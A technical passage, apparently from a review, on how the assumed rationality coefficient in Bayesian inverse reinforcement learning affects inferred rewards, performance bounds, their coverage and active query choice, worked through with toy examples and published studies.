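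Trinh and colleagues also had the robot request each demonstration from the state where its current policy had the highest Value-at-Risk. In their tests, they found that this reduced the share of states it needed to see by about 13% with no loss of accuracy. But a robot with an overconfident posterior would be unlikely to request demonstrations for the decisions on which it was confidently wrong.

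Trinh and colleagues tested their stopping rule with imperfect teachers by varying the percentage of suboptimal demonstrations. The rule's accuracy stayed above 95% until around 30% of demonstrations were suboptimal. False positives, in which the robot stopped although its true regret was above the threshold, rose faster but stayed below 5% until around 20% were suboptimal. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the method is decently robust to noise.

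Every false positive is a failed bound, because the robot stops only when the bound is no higher than the threshold. But a bound can fail without causing a false positive. If the threshold is 0.3, the bound is 0.1 and the true regret is 0.2, the bound has failed, but the decision to stop still counts as correct. A false-positive rate below 5% therefore doesn't show that the bound had 95% coverage. This may partly explain why these results look more encouraging than Brown and Niekum's at a coefficient of 50. Differences in the tasks and in how well the assumed coefficient suited the noise may also contribute.

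The number of demonstrations showed no clear trend as the noise increased, and stayed within about 6% across all noise levels. Noisier demonstrations contain less information about the reward, so a learner that accounted for the noise would normally need more of them. A learner with a fixed coefficient doesn't update its estimate of the person's reliability. If it kept stopping at about the same point, we would expect the rate of false positives to rise, as it did.

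The study with 11 people provides a small test with human rather than simulated mistakes. Participants knew the reward they were teaching, because the researchers showed it to them in the grid task and they chose the weights themselves in the driving task. Even so, an average of 14% of demonstrations were suboptimal in the grid task and 8% in the driving task. Both figures are below the 20% at which false positives became a concern in simulation. But human mistakes may be harder to handle than simulated noise at the same rate if people keep making the same mistake in the same situation.

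The robot also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated teacher at the same threshold of 0.3. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose informative situations to demonstrate, whereas the simulation picked states at random. That is plausible and would be a legitimate reason to stop early. But an overconfident posterior would also make the robot stop early, and participants' ratings of the final policy can't distinguish between the two explanations. A similar study could test for overconfidence by calculating the robot's true regret when it stopped and comparing it with the bound, since every participant had an explicit set of reward weights.

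## Is it safer to assume too little rationality than too much?

Nobody knows a real person's coefficient exactly, so whoever sets β̂ has to decide whether to err high or low. Ghosal and colleagues recommend assuming too little rationality when no accurate estimate is available. Simulations support this advice for a robot choosing a policy after a few demonstrations. The evidence is weaker for performance bounds, and a low β̂ can do harm when the robot also chooses which questions to ask.

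### Evidence for erring low

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people on 10×10 grids with four colours of tile, where the reward has one weight per colour. They fixed the weight vector's length at 1 and approximated the possible rewards with 1,000 points to compute the posterior without sampling. The simulated person gave five pieces of feedback of one type: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or emergency stops, in which the person watches the robot move and chooses when to stop it. The robot then followed the best policy for the posterior's mean reward, and the researchers measured its normalised regret.

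They compared a default β̂ of 1 with the true value and with a value fitted to separate data. The default led to clearly higher regret than the true value when the person was much noisier than the default implied, but did about as well when the person was more reliable.

A weakness of this comparison is that the default was always 1, so the learner overestimated rationality only for noisy people and underestimated it only for reliable ones. Reliable people give good feedback, which a learner can use well even if it misinterprets it. Part of the asymmetry may therefore come from how reliable the people were rather than from the direction of the error.

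A smaller test varied the assumed coefficient, β̂, instead. The simulated people were myopic, meaning they gave too little weight to later rewards. Their coefficient was 1 when their choices were judged by their own short-sighted values, but they were less reliable when judged by the true reward. Lowering β̂ from 1 to 0.5 brought the regret closer to the learner's regret with a fitted coefficient, and raising it to 5 made the regret worse.

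The six-cell room shows how such an asymmetry can arise. Suppose the penalty for crossing the rug is either 4 or 2.9, with equal prior probability. Walking around is better by 1 if the penalty is 4 and worse by 0.1 if it is 2.9. The learner sees the first move of each of three trips, then takes the route that is best for its posterior mean penalty. The table gives its average loss.

| True β* | Assumed β̂ = 0.2 | Assumed β̂ = 1 | Assumed β̂ = 5 |
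|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The robot loses 0.26 on average when it overestimates the person's rationality and 0.04 when it underestimates it. With a β̂ of 5, the robot crosses the rug after seeing the person make a single move towards it, because someone that rational would almost never make a mistake that loses 1. With a β̂ of 0.2 or 1, the robot walks around the rug whatever it sees, because crossing would gain at most 0.1 and could lose 1.

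The low coefficient does well here because the learner's choice then depends mostly on the prior, which favours the cautious route. Suppose instead that the penalty is 4 but the learner starts with only a 5% probability that it is. A person with a coefficient of 5 has a 98% chance of walking around the rug on all three trips. After seeing this, a learner that assumes a coefficient of 1 or 5 also walks around, but one that assumes 0.2 still crosses the rug and loses 1. Its 95% bound is also 1, so the bound does cover the loss.

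In the QVIRL experiment described earlier, Bajgar and colleagues tested each true coefficient with every assumed one, which avoids the weakness in the first comparison. A low β̂ worked best when QVIRL had few demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 7 and then 15, the size of the mismatch explained more of the differences in performance. Overall, they conclude that slightly underestimating the coefficient appears better than overestimating it.

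QVIRL uses β̂ to turn action values into probabilities, so the paper's score, which is based on the probability of the best action, can change with β̂ even if the learned values stay the same. The result is useful for setting β̂ in QVIRL, but a low β̂ may have helped only because of QVIRL's approximations, so other methods may behave differently.

### Does the advice carry over to bounds?

Neither group measured how often a bound holds (its coverage) when β̂ is wrong. Regret and the probability placed on the best action are poor substitutes because both can stay the same while coverage changes.

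In the original version of the room, for example, the rug penalties are 4 and 2. After three trips, the robot follows the majority of the moves whatever β̂ is, so its average loss is 0.18 for every β̂ above 0. A test based on regret would therefore not distinguish a β̂ of 0.2 from one of 5, yet coverage of the 95% bound is 100% at 0.2 and 82% at 5. With penalties of 4 and 2.9, a true coefficient of 1 and a β̂ of 5, the average loss is six times as high as with the correct coefficient, but coverage is still 91%. In some of the cases where the robot wrongly crosses the rug, its posterior leaves just enough probability on the higher penalty to keep the bound at 1.

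The case for erring toward a low β̂ when computing performance bounds therefore rests mostly on theoretical argument. A lower β̂ weakens the evidence from each demonstration, so the posterior stays closer to the prior and keeps more probability on rewards under which the robot's policy does badly. This raises the upper quantiles of the loss, so the bound is higher and holds more often. Brown and Niekum's results with a noisy demonstrator fit this argument, since their bounds were accurate for coefficients up to 10 and often failed at 50.

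The argument is sound in the extreme case. With a β̂ of 0, the robot learns nothing, so the posterior equals the prior. If the prior is right and the robot uses it to choose its policy, the 95% bound holds at least 95% of the time. The same guarantee applies when β̂ equals β*, but not for the values in between.

An earlier example shows how badly it can do there. The rug's penalty is 4 or 3.1 with equal probability, the true coefficient is 50, and the learner sees the first moves of ten trips. It then chooses a route in a second room, where the detour's penalty is 3.5. The table shows how often the learner's 95% bound holds.

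| Assumed β̂ | Coverage of the 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 50 (correct) | 100% |
| 500 | 100% |

After observing ten moves away from the rug, a learner that assumes a rationality coefficient of 1 or 10 assigns high probability to a penalty of 4. If the true penalty is 3.1, the robot takes the wrong route in the second room and usually reports a bound of 0. With an assumed coefficient of 500, the posterior remains uncertain and the reported bound is 0.4. In this example, assuming ten times too much rationality is harmless, but assuming five times too little leads the robot to take the wrong route and usually report a bound of 0.

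The example is contrived, since it needs two candidate rewards with the same best option in the demonstrated choice but different best options in a later one, and a person who is almost never wrong. But robots often use a learned reward in situations where nobody has given demonstrations, and expert demonstrators can be very reliable. Someone who lowers β̂ for safety therefore can't assume that every reduction makes the bound more conservative.

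More data can also turn a safe underestimate into an unsafe one when the reward has a fixed scale. In the example with one unknown weight, the bound computed with a β̂ of 0.5 held after 100 choices and failed after 1,000. Advice from experiments with five pieces of feedback, or fifteen demonstrations, may not apply to a robot that watches someone for months.

Ghosal and colleagues found a related problem even with little data. When the learner underestimated the person's rationality, its regret hardly changed, but the squared error of its inferred weights went up. They attribute this to the fact that adding a constant to a reward can change the weights a lot without changing behaviour. The averaging may also contribute, because every reward in their grids has a length of 1 but the average of many different ones is shorter. A mean with the right direction but half the right length has a squared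 error of 0.25, even though it has the same best policy as the true reward. The error would matter if the robot had to weigh this reward against a known cost, such as the price of the electricity it uses.

### The cost of a loose bound

A bound that is too high rarely misleads anyone, but it can make a good robot unusable. In the original room, the robot that watched trips until its bound reached 0 needed a lead of 15 trips when it assumed a coefficient of 0.2, but a lead of only three when it assumed the correct value of 1. Someone willing to demonstrate at most 14 trips can never produce a lead of 15, but will produce a lead of three 96% of the time.

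Whether the extra caution is worth it depends on what happens when the robot doesn't pass. If a person keeps doing the task safely, a delay does little harm. If the alternative is a worse robot or no help at all, the loose bound also does harm, which a coverage test would not show. A developer who finds the bound too demanding may also relax the threshold, which would remove some of the protection that the low coefficient was supposed to give.

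### Asking the right question

When a robot chooses what feedback to request, β̂ affects both its choice and how it interprets the response. Ghosal and colleagues have the robot pick the request with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount the response would reduce the posterior's entropy.

"The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types" found that the most informative type of feedback depends on β, even when β is the same for every type. Demonstrations are the most informative when β is high, but comparisons are more informative when β is low. This is surprising, because someone who gives a demonstration chooses among everything they could do, while a comparison offers only two options.

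A small example shows why the change happens. A person can choose from four kinds of fruit and six other objects. Their favourite fruit is worth 1 to them, and everything else is worth 0. The robot initially assigns each fruit an equal probability of being the favourite. It can let the person take any item, which works like a demonstration, or offer a choice between two of the fruits. The table below gives the expected information gain in bits.

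| β | Free choice from the table | Choice between two fruits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.76 | 0.47 |

A careful person who can take anything will almost always take their favourite fruit, so their choice reveals which one it is. A comparison between two fruits can provide at most half a bit of information, because half the time the favourite isn't one of the two. A careless person who can take anything will often take one of the six other objects, which doesn't reveal which fruit they like. The comparison removes those objects, so even a careless person has to choose between fruits. Ghosal and colleagues constructed a similar problem with many uninformative options, in which demonstrations became more informative than comparisons at a β of around 1.

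A β̂ that is too low can therefore make the robot ask a less informative question. If the person's coefficient is 5 but the robot assumes 0.5, it offers two fruits and gains 0.47 bits, whereas a free choice would have given it 1.76 bits.

The problem gets worse when people are better at some types of feedback than others. In one experiment, Ghosal and colleagues gave the simulated person a coefficient of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. The default was 1 for all three, which was ten times too high for demonstrations and ten times too low for comparisons. They then supplied the correct coefficients for choosing questions, interpreting answers, both or neither. Having the correct coefficients was particularly important for choosing questions.

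In the fruit example, with the same true values, a free choice provides about 0.0006 bits and a comparison 0.5 bits. A robot that assumes a coefficient of 1 for both expects 0.083 bits from the free choice and 0.080 from the comparison, so it asks for the free choice and learns almost nothing. Underestimating the coefficient for comparisons is enough to cause this mistake. If the person's coefficient for free choices were 1, the robot would still ask for a free choice and gain about a sixth of the information a comparison would provide.

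In a further experiment, the robot assumed a coefficient of 10 for all three types of feedback, while the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The correct coefficients mattered more for interpreting answers than for choosing questions. Ghosal and colleagues explain that when the robot had the correct values only for choosing questions, it still mostly asked for demonstrations but then trusted them far too much. When they made comparisons the most reliable type and kept the assumed value too high for all three, the correct coefficients mattered both for choosing questions and for interpreting answers.

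*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports a case where overestimation did little damage. Its method partly uses each teacher's coefficient to decide which conversation to show to which teacher. Performance remained stable when the researchers added a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3 to the coefficients. However, they used the inflated values only to choose conversations and teachers, so the test doesn't measure the overconfidence that comes from interpreting answers with too high a β̂. Adding similar amounts to every coefficient may also leave the best teachers near the top of the ranking. The default in the previous experiments, by contrast, treated very different types of feedback as equally reliable.

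### Learning from preferences

*Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) and *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) both varied the assumed coefficient for a learner that starts with recorded preferences and then gathers its own experience. The first studied bandit problems, in which each choice has an immediate reward and no later consequences, and the second studied tasks with many steps. The true coefficient was 10 in both. Performance fell as the assumed value moved away from 10, but the learner still did better than the competing methods. Neither paper's discussion of the results separates values that were too high from values that were too low.

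Both also tested a rater who always chose the option they judged better. Any finite β̂ underestimates such a rater's reliability, and the learners again beat their competitors. This supports the view that underestimating a very reliable rater is tolerable, at least for the quality of the final policy. Like the grid experiments, these tests did not measure the coverage of a bound.

For language models, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* shows that a low coefficient gives no protection when people mostly err in the same direction. The researchers simulated preferences between a correct answer and one reflecting a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. Three out of four labels favoured the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model.

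Before this training, the model answered correctly 42% of the time on the larger of two test sets. Afterwards it was correct about 2% of the time, whether the fixed β̂ was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. When the labels were evenly split, the model trained with a β̂ of 1 was correct 48% of the time. The drop in accuracy therefore came from which answers most labels favored, and a uniform β̂ doesn't change that.

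This follows from the likelihood. If three quarters of the labels favour the biased answer, the best-fitting reward model gives it a reward 1.1/β̂ higher than the other answer's. Lowering β̂ from 1 to 0.1 therefore widens the gap from 1.1 to 11 but leaves the biased answer ranked first. With a strong prior or very few labels, a lower β̂ would slow the learner's move towards the wrong answer. With many labels, the learner needs a way to tell which ones to trust less. When the researchers gave each comparison its own β, based on another language model's estimate of how likely the label was to be biased, the share of correct answers rose to 68%.

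## Can the coefficient be inferred together with the reward?

A learner doesn't have to choose β̂ in advance. It can treat the coefficient as another unknown with its own prior, and infer it from the same demonstrations as the reward:

P(R, β | D) ∝ P(D | R, β) × P(R) × P(β).

Inferring β together with the reward can remove much of the overconfidence caused by fixing β̂ at a high value. It works less well when the person makes the same mistake repeatedly, and in some tasks no number of demonstrations can separate β from the size of the reward.

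### Sampling both unknowns

The sampler needs only one change. Each step of its random walk can now propose a new β as well as new reward weights, so it produces a list of pairs (R, β). The learner then computes the bound from the sampled rewards as before, ignoring the coefficients. This averages over β:

P(R | D) = ∫ P(R, β | D) dβ.

Inferring β along with the reward adds little computation. The optimal action values depend only on the reward, so a step that changes only β can reuse them. With the soft values that Ghosal and colleagues use, such a step has to recompute the values because they also depend on β.

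Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, sampled the reward and β together in this way. Their prior on β was Gamma(1,1), which has a mean of 1 and gives values above 5 a probability of only 0.7%. Their *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) also puts a prior on the coefficient.

Anyone reusing the 2011 sampler should check its acceptance rule. The printed algorithm divides the likelihood by the prior densities, although its proposals already come from the prior. Implemented as printed, the rule cancels the prior on β. The derivation in the same paper implies that the rule should compare only the likelihoods.

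Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the method on random decision processes and mazes, with 100 random environments per experiment and Boltzmann demonstrators of varying reliability. The policies it learned did better than the demonstrators, even when the demonstrators were nearly optimal. Three earlier methods did not improve on the demonstrators on average. But those methods also differed from the new one in other ways besides how they treat β, so the comparison doesn't show how much inferring β contributed.

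### Three trips with an unknown coefficient

The six-cell room illustrates joint inference with very little data. As before, the rug costs 4 or 2 with equal probability, and the learner sees the first moves of three trips. The learner now also assigns equal prior probability to coefficients of 1 and 5. The table shows the posterior probability of the cost that most of the moves favour.

| First moves | β̂ fixed at 1 | β̂ fixed at 5 | β inferred | Posterior probability that β is 5 |
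|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to one | 0.73 | 0.993 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Three identical | 0.953 | 0.9999997 | 0.986 | 0.70 |

A two-to-one split contains at least one mistake whichever cost is true. Someone with a coefficient of 5 makes a mistake in fewer than 1% of these choices, so the split lowers the probability of that coefficient from 0.50 to 0.03. The learner then interprets the moves almost as it would with β fixed at 1. Its 95% bound is 1 after a split and 0 after three identical moves. If β* is 1, the bound holds 98% of the time, the same as with β̂ correctly fixed at 1 and more often than the 82% with β̂ fixed at 5.

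In the remaining 2% of cases, the person makes three mistakes in a row. The moves agree, so they look like the choices of a reliable person with the opposite preference. The learner raises the probability of the high coefficient to 0.70 and gives the wrong cost a probability of 0.986, compared with 0.953 if β̂ were correctly fixed at 1. Joint inference therefore makes the learner more confident in the wrong cost when the mistakes are consistent.

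That extra confidence is justified on average if half of all people really have a coefficient of 5, because those people then produce most sets of identical moves. But it isn't justified for people with a coefficient of 1, whose three moves, when they agree, point to the true cost 95.3% of the time, not 98.6%. The guarantee for a correct joint model averages over the priors on both β and rewards, so it doesn't ensure 95% coverage for each kind of person.

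More trips make the coefficient easier to infer in this example. If β* is 1, the learner favours a coefficient of 5 in 41% of cases after three trips but only 4% after ten, because ten choices by such a person usually include at least two mistakes.

### Why a single estimate of β is not enough

A simpler method is to pick the most probable β and compute the reward posterior as if that value were certain. After three identical moves in the room, the most probable β is 5. Fixing β at 5 raises the probability of the favoured cost from 0.986 to 0.9999997, because nearly all of the remaining doubt came from the possibility that β was 1.

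After three identical moves, averaging over β keeps the 99% bound at 1, so it always holds. Using a single estimate of β lowers the bound to 0, and for people whose β is 1 it holds only 98% of the time. The problem is worse without a prior on β. Identical moves become more likely as β rises, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of β is infinite and the learner rules out the other cost completely.

Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the same Gamma(1,1) prior on β and searched for the single pair (R, β) with the highest joint posterior density. Their method also learned the mean and spread of the reward prior from the data.

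They compared it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning at a fixed coefficient of 1, on grids of up to 24×24 cells. With optimal demonstrators, the new method inferred a coefficient much higher than 1 and had significantly lower loss. They also tested demonstrators who chose at random among all actions within a distance ε of the best. The fixed-coefficient learner did best at an intermediate ε, where a coefficient of 1 fit the behaviour, and worse on either side. The new method did better than this learner at every ε.

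These results support adapting to the demonstrator, but they don't isolate the effect of β, because a learner that can also adjust the prior on rewards can explain reliable behaviour with larger rewards instead of a higher coefficient. The same method predicted the routes of San Francisco taxi drivers on 1,861 trips more accurately than the other methods tested, though the drivers' true rewards are unknown.

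To defend single reward estimates, Choi and Kim give an example with five states arranged in a row. The demonstrations contain the best action in every state, but in one state a different action is best under the posterior's average reward. The most probable reward doesn't have this problem. However, a policy's return is linear in the reward, so the policy that is best for the average reward also has the highest expected return under the posterior. Whichever reward the robot uses to choose its policy, computing a Value-at-Risk bound still requires the whole posterior.

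*Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) gives every demonstrated action its own reliability between 0 and 1. The method is meant for data such as taxi routes, where most drivers are experienced and honest but a few are new or take detours to raise the fare. Its prior therefore favours reliabilities near 1 while allowing a few near 0.

Their method is a form of expectation maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first estimates how reliable each action is, given the current reward estimate. An action that looks clearly wrong under that estimate gets a low reliability. The second re-estimates the reward, giving unreliable actions little weight. They report significant improvements on synthetic and real vehicle-routing data.

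This approach suits a demonstrator who is usually right and occasionally acts at random, like the one in Brown and Niekum's noisy experiment. But the outcome may depend on the starting reward. If that reward is badly wrong, the first step can mark good actions as unreliable, and the second can then give them little or no weight. The method also averages over the reliabilities but keeps only one reward, so it gives no distribution of losses for computing a bound.

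### When choices cannot separate β from the reward

In the room, the learner could infer β because both candidate rewards made one route better by exactly 1. In the example with one unknown weight, the gap between options a and b isn't fixed, because the weight is that gap. A person with a coefficient of 1 and a weight of 0.8 behaves the same as a person with a coefficient of 5 and a weight of 0.16, so the learner can't tell them apart by observing more choices.

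Suppose the learner assigns equal prior probability to coefficients of 1 and 5, and a uniform prior to weights between −1 and 1. As the number of choices grows, the posterior probability of a coefficient of 1 approaches 0.83. This exceeds one half because a coefficient of 5 with a random weight would usually produce much more lopsided choices. The learner therefore ends up assigning probability 0.83 to a weight of 0.8 and 0.17 to a weight of 0.16, and observing more choices does not resolve this uncertainty.

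This lasting uncertainty is useful when the robot must decide whether to give up 0.5 to get option a. It expects a to be worth 0.69 more than b, so it makes the trade. If the weight is really 0.16, it loses 0.34, which equals its 95% bound. The bound holds for both people. With β̂ fixed at 5, the robot refused the trade and its bound failed.

The protection depends on the prior on β. If the prior gives a coefficient of 1 a probability of only 1%, unlimited choices raise that probability to 4.8%, just below the 5% that a 95% bound can ignore. The robot again refuses to pay and reports a bound of 0, even though its model includes the true coefficient and the true reward.

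A continuous prior makes the dependence easier to see. In the next table, the learner's prior covers a range of β and gives every doubling within that range the same probability. The learner has seen unlimited choices, so it knows that β times the weight is 0.8. Its posterior is uniform over the range of weights in the second column. In every row, the robot gives up 0.5 for option a.

| Allowed range for β | Possible weights after unlimited choices | 95% bound on the loss |
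|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.40 to 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 to 5 | 0.16 to 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 to 10 | 0.08 to 1 | 0.37 |

The width of the posterior here comes entirely from the range of β the learner allowed at the start, so a researcher who reports the bound without the prior on β leaves out the assumption that determines it.

Using only the most probable pair of coefficient and weight works badly in this example. A Gamma(1,1) prior gives lower coefficients a higher density, so this pair combines the lowest coefficient that fits the choices with the largest allowed weight. With unlimited choices, that is a β of 0.8 and a weight of 1. A robot using this estimate would give up 0.9 for something worth 0.8. Averaging over the same posterior would instead take the uncertainty about the weight into account, with 95% of the probability between 0.23 and 0.98.

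Fixing the overall size of the reward can make β identifiable. In the earlier choice between fruits, an apple is worth 0.8 to the person and a pear 0.2, and the learner knows that the two values sum to 1. From how often the person takes each fruit, the learner finds log odds of 0.8 and 0.2. Each is β times the fruit's value, so they sum to β. The learner therefore infers that β is 1 and recovers both values. This avoids the bad choices that came from fixing β̂ at 0.5 or 5, but it needs a fair amount of data, since the standard error of the estimated coefficient is still about 0.3 after 100 offers of each fruit.

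The choices alone don't determine the reward's scale, so the rule that the values sum to 1 fixes it by assumption. If the true values are twice as large and the person's coefficient is 0.5 instead of 1, the choice probabilities are the same. The learner still gets the ratio between the fruits' values right, so it can choose between them, but it underestimates both values relative to an outside cost. Normalised regret doesn't depend on the reward's scale, so joint inference is better suited to bounds on normalised regret than to bounds in units of reward.

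### Taking the highest bound over a range of β

Someone who doesn't trust any prior on β can compute a bound for every coefficient in a plausible range and report the highest:

B(D) = the maximum over β between L and U of the 95% bound computed with β.

The learner has to evaluate the same policy at each value. If the true coefficient is in the range, B(D) is at least as high as the bound computed with that coefficient. So if that bound holds at least 95% of the time, B(D) does as well. This guarantee holds for each coefficient in the range, whereas averaging guarantees 95% only on average over the prior on β.

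In the third row of the last table, β can be anywhere between 0.2 and 5, and averaging over that range gives a bound of 0.30. This bound fails for a person with β = 5 and a weight of 0.16, who would make the observed choices, because paying 0.5 on their behalf loses 0.34. Taking the maximum over the range instead gives a bound of 0.34, which holds.

This caution can make the bound useless. In the six-cell room with costs of 4 and 2, the lowest coefficient in the range determines the maximum. If the range starts at 1, the bound falls to 0 after three identical moves. If it starts at 0.2, the bound reaches 0 only when one route leads by 15 trips, and if it starts at 0.1, by 30. If the range includes 0, the bound never falls.

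Averaging works better when the range of coefficients reaches down to 0. The Gamma(1,1) prior includes coefficients arbitrarily close to 0, but five identical moves are enough to bring the averaged 95% bound down to 0. The prior gives limited weight to people who choose almost at random, and consistent choices make such people even less probable.

The lowest coefficient doesn't always give the highest bound. In the one-weight example, the highest coefficient does, because a more reliable person must care less about option a to choose b so often. The same can happen with rug costs of 4 and 3.1, where a coefficient of 50 leaves the posterior less certain than a coefficient of 1. A learner therefore has to search the whole range.

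### Calibrating on a known reward

A learner can infer β times the reward from a person's choices, so it can find β if it already knows the reward. Ghosal and colleagues fitted their coefficients this way. They gave a simulated person four randomly chosen reward functions, asked for five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that made the responses most likely. The learner then used that β to infer a new, unknown reward.

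With simulated Boltzmann demonstrators, the fitted coefficient led to about the same regret as the true one. The average error in the coefficient was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops. An error of that size is negligible if the true coefficient is 1, but large if it is 0.1.

A small calibration set can leave the coefficient very uncertain. If a person with a coefficient of 1 makes 20 choices between options whose values differ by 1, the standard error of the fitted coefficient is about 0.5. Twenty full demonstrations would usually provide more information, because each contains many choices.

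The error matters if the learner treats the fitted value as exact. If the person happens to choose the better option 16 times out of 20, the maximum-likelihood coefficient is 1.39. In the one-weight example, a learner that fixes β̂ at this value settles on a weight of 0.58. After 1,000 choices, the true weight of 0.8 is about 4.5 posterior standard deviations from that estimate. The learner could avoid this by using the whole calibration posterior for β as its prior in the next task, instead of a single estimate.

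Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers made demonstrations harder by adding slippery controls. For each person, they treated each reward in turn as unknown and fitted the coefficient on the other four, which gave 35 trials.

The fitted coefficient led to lower regret than the default of 1 when the robot learned from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request. These results are evidence that people's reliability on one assigned reward helps predict their reliability on another in the same interface.

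Fitting β to behaviour under a known reward gives weaker evidence about ordinary use. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes researchers can get a person to adopt a known reward. A person who follows a list of colours and point values may choose more or less carefully than one who pursues their own goals. For behaviour under an unknown reward, Ghosal and colleagues suggest fitting β by averaging over the possible rewards. This is joint inference again, and it has the same difficulty in separating β from the reward.

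None of these studies measured how often a performance bound holds when the learner infers β. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report the loss of the learned policies, as do Choi and Kim, and Ghosal and colleagues report regret and errors in the inferred reward. Bajgar and colleagues measured the coverage of intervals for rewards, but they gave the learner the correct β. In August 2026 they still listed inferring β along with the action values as future work.

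The seven-person study comes close to the missing experiment. The researchers knew the true reward in every trial, so they could have computed a 95% bound each time and counted the failures. If the trials were independent and coverage was 95%, five or more failures in 35 trials would happen 3% of the time. A study of that size could therefore detect a badly overconfident bound, but not a coverage shortfall of a few percentage points.

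### People with systematic biases

Joint inference considers many values of β, but all of them describe a Boltzmann demonstrator. Suppose someone always walks across the rug out of habit, although doing so carries a penalty of 4. After ten trips, a learner that fixes β̂ at 1 assigns the true penalty a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A learner that allows β to be 1 or 5 assigns it about 1 in 500,000, because it treats the person's consistency as evidence of reliability.

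A fitted coefficient can help with other biases that look more like random noise. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who gave too little weight to later rewards, focused on the most intense moment of a trip, or were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. They compared a learner using the default coefficient of 1 with one using a fitted coefficient and one given the exact bias.

For demonstrations, fitting the coefficient lowered regret for the first two groups but not for the optimists and pessimists. For people who were both short-sighted and focused on intense moments, average normalised regret was 0.37 with the default coefficient, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with the correct model of the bias.

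Part of the explanation is that the best-fitting β carries over between rewards better for some biases than for others. For short-sighted people, it was nearly the same whatever reward they pursued, so a β calibrated on known rewards also suited the unknown one. It varied more for optimists. At the strongest levels of optimism and pessimism, no combination of candidate reward and β reproduced the behaviour well.

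A good fit doesn't guarantee the right reward either. For extremely short-sighted people, with a discount factor of 0.1, the best-fitting β was stable and the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour closely. But every candidate reward fitted about equally well, so the learner did worse than one given the true bias. A researcher who checks only how well the model predicts the demonstrations would miss this problem.

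Choi and Kim found a similar limit with demonstrators who planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. Inferring β led to significantly better policies than fixing it at 1, but those policies were no better than the demonstrators' own. They point out that these demonstrators are reliable about the near future and random about everything after it, which a constant β can't represent.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that treating a biased person as noisily rational can be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. They simulated a range of biases by changing how people calculate the value of their actions. They scored posteriors mainly by the average of −log(probability of the true reward), which heavily penalises confidence in a wrong reward. A learner can do worse than the prior on this measure if it treats consistent mistakes as strong evidence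 for the wrong reward.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one, if the learner has the right model. For example, a rational driver may stay in the same lane whether they like high or low speeds, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake. Random mistakes can also help, because people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the frequency of a mistake indicates how much reward it loses. But the learner needs to know β to convert that frequency into an amount of reward, and it loses some of this information when it has to infer β too.

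The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. If a person is known to be short-sighted, adding an uncertain discount factor to the model may therefore be more useful than widening the prior on β.

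## What changes when confidence is estimated separately for each situation?

Most people choose more carefully in some situations than in others, which a single β can't represent. Someone may choose well in familiar situations and badly when tired or unable to see. In some situations, they may also care about something the reward model leaves out, which makes sensible choices look like mistakes. A learner can estimate a separate β for each situation, so that unreliable choices don't weaken the evidence from reliable ones. But it then has to work out which choices are unreliable, often from the same few demonstrations it uses to infer the reward.

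### Four trips, two of them in the dark

Suppose a person crosses the six-cell room twice with the lights on and twice with them off, and the learner records the first move of each trip. The rug penalty is either 4 or 2, with equal prior probability. The person's rationality coefficient is 5 in the light and 1 in the dark, but the learner's prior gives equal probability to 1 and 5 for any coefficient. The learner can use one coefficient for all four trips, or separate, independent coefficients for the light and dark trips.

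In the table, both trips in the light start with a move down, which supports a cost of 4. The last three columns show the posterior probability of that cost.

| Moves in the dark | One shared β, inferred | Separate β, inferred | Separate β, correct values (5 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.999994 |
| One down, one right | 0.89 | 0.955 | 0.99995 |
| Both right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.9997 |

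In the middle row, one of the two moves in the dark must be a mistake. With a shared β, this mistake lowers the probability that β is 5 from 0.50 to 0.05, so the learner also discounts the moves in the light. With a separate β for each situation, the mistake affects only the β for the dark. The probability that the person is reliable in the light rises to 0.62, and the 95% bound falls from 1 to 0.

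If this person repeated the four trips many times, the bound would fall to 0 in 92% of repetitions with separate coefficients and in 53% with a shared one. It would hold at least 99.9% of the time either way, so separate coefficients make the bound more useful here with almost no loss of coverage.

Separate coefficients help in the bottom row only if the learner already knows their values. Two consistent moves in the dark look as reliable as two consistent moves in the light, so the learner can't tell which pair to discount. It needs outside information, such as a calibration test in the dark.

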